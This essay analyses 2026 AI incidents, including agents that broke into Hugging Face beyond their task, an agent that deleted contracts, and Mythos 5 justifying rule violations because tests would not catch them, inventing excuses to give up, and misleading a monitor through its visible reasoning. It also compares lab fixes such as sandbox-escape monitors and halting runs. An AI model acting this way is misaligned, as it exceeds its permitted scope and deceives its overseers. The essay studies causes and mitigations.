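Some people reject the choice between better specifications and better alignment. In July 2026, Scott Alexander responded to commentators who played down the Hugging Face attack because the AI was only following instructions. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips. Like the AI in the Hugging Face attack, it does what it was told, and the failure is in what the instruction left out.

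Narayanan and Kapoor, who think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, define misalignment similarly. In their definition, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command didn't match what people intended because objectives are hard to specify completely. By that definition, if specification failures cause most incidents, then misalignment causes most incidents.

This view is more convincing about training, where the reward is a specification that produces the model's habits, than about the attack itself. The agents had clear instructions and often wrote that the attack was outside their task, although Alexander assumed that the prompt had not ruled out hacking other companies. A more complete instruction might have deterred the agents, but they already knew the limit without it.

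The two problems also call for different skills. Someone has to talk to a clinic's staff to find out that it needs emergency appointments, while getting a model to stay within a limit it can already state requires changes to its training. It is reasonable to call both "alignment", but a laboratory has to consider the difference when it hires.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to their 2026 incidents with changes to the model and its surroundings.

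| Target | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hardened environments and requirements for outside testers | Fewer network routes out, isolated virtual machines and independent firewalls |
| Monitoring and response | Live monitors that block sandbox escapes, and wider review of transcripts | Monitoring of visible reasoning, alerts at all hours and tools to halt runs |
| Training environments and data | Manual review of high-risk environments, and repair or removal of flawed ones | Stricter filtering of artificial training data |
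| Model behaviour | More alignment training, and new tests for recklessness and biased reasoning | Rewards that discourage unsafe acts, and training on honesty and contact between agents |

The measures for training environments respond most directly to a suspected source of the defects. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful actions. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand.

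OpenAI's changes to monitoring address the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says that its new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But these monitors rely partly on visible reasoning, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors about Mythos 5, so a model defect can weaken a safeguard meant to catch it.

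Instructions received the least attention. OpenAI's plan doesn't change its test prompts, although the production prompt and harness had made attacks far rarer in its preliminary tests. One likely reason is that these tests measure what a model can do with few restrictions, which a cautious prompt would interfere with. Anthropic's requirements for outside testers may cover prompts.

Critics disagreed about whether such responses had the right emphasis. Mowshowitz complained in July that OpenAI was treating a training problem as a security problem, and OpenAI's later plan for training partly addresses this complaint. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue.

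Neither company has published enough to show how it divided its effort. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, but there is no comparable figure for alignment. Because both companies changed many things at once, a fall in incidents would not show which change worked. They could find out by testing old and new models in both the old and new environments, using simulated targets.

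### Matching the work to the cause

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. The causes of past incidents suggest how to divide the work, and several measures address more than one cause.

| Work | Main cause it addresses | Other causes it can reduce |
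|---|---|---|
| Eliciting requirements | Specification failure | Environment failure, by exposing a wrong assumption |
| Stating scope | Specification failure | Model defect, if the reminder comes at the right time |
| Repairing training environments | Model defect | Faulty rewards and tasks behind the defect |
| Teaching models to stop and ask | Model defect | Specification and environment failures that the agent reports in time |
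| Limiting permissions | Specification failure | Model defect and environment failure, by containing the harm |

Eliciting requirements means finding out what people need and what could hurt them before building a system. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using an automated system to classify risk. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that designers should have considered what a false accusation does to a family, which would have led them to require a proper way to challenge one. That requirement would have protected families from both a bad model and a bad policy. Current agents can't take over this work because they miss most of the omissions that expert reviewers find.

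Stating scope takes less work, because a sentence in the prompt may be enough. The effect of a reminder on Mythos 5 faded within three turns, so a harness could repeat the limit before each risky action instead of stating it once at the start.

Repairing training environments is specification work that improves the model. Anthropic sorted the training episodes in which Mythos 5 had justified violating a constraint, and in 42% of them the model had reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. Better checks would remove the reward for that reasoning. But OpenAI says the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure, and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Developers will therefore also need training methods that work despite some faulty tasks.

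Teaching models to stop and ask is useful whether the instructions have a gap or a tool has failed. It would have helped with the deleted contracts, the impossible hacking tasks and the contradictory programming tests. It can also go too far. In 19% of the same Mythos 5 episodes, the model had invented an excuse to give up, so a reward for stopping has to distinguish real obstacles from invented ones. The agent also needs a working way to stop, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked, and someone to answer its questions. Waymo's cars requested help during the San Francisco power cut, but too many did so at once.

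Limiting permissions works even when nobody knows which cause will produce the next incident. In the example with 100 units of harm, a limit that blocked one harmful act in ten, whatever its cause, would prevent 10 units, compared with 7 from work on specifications and environments and 12 from work on the model. Limits on working time could also help, because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

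A strict limit also blocks legitimate work, and a firm that finds its agent useless will probably remove the limit. Requiring actions to be reversible is often a better compromise. The accounting firm could have let its agent move old files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them, which would have saved the contracts and freed the disk space a month later.
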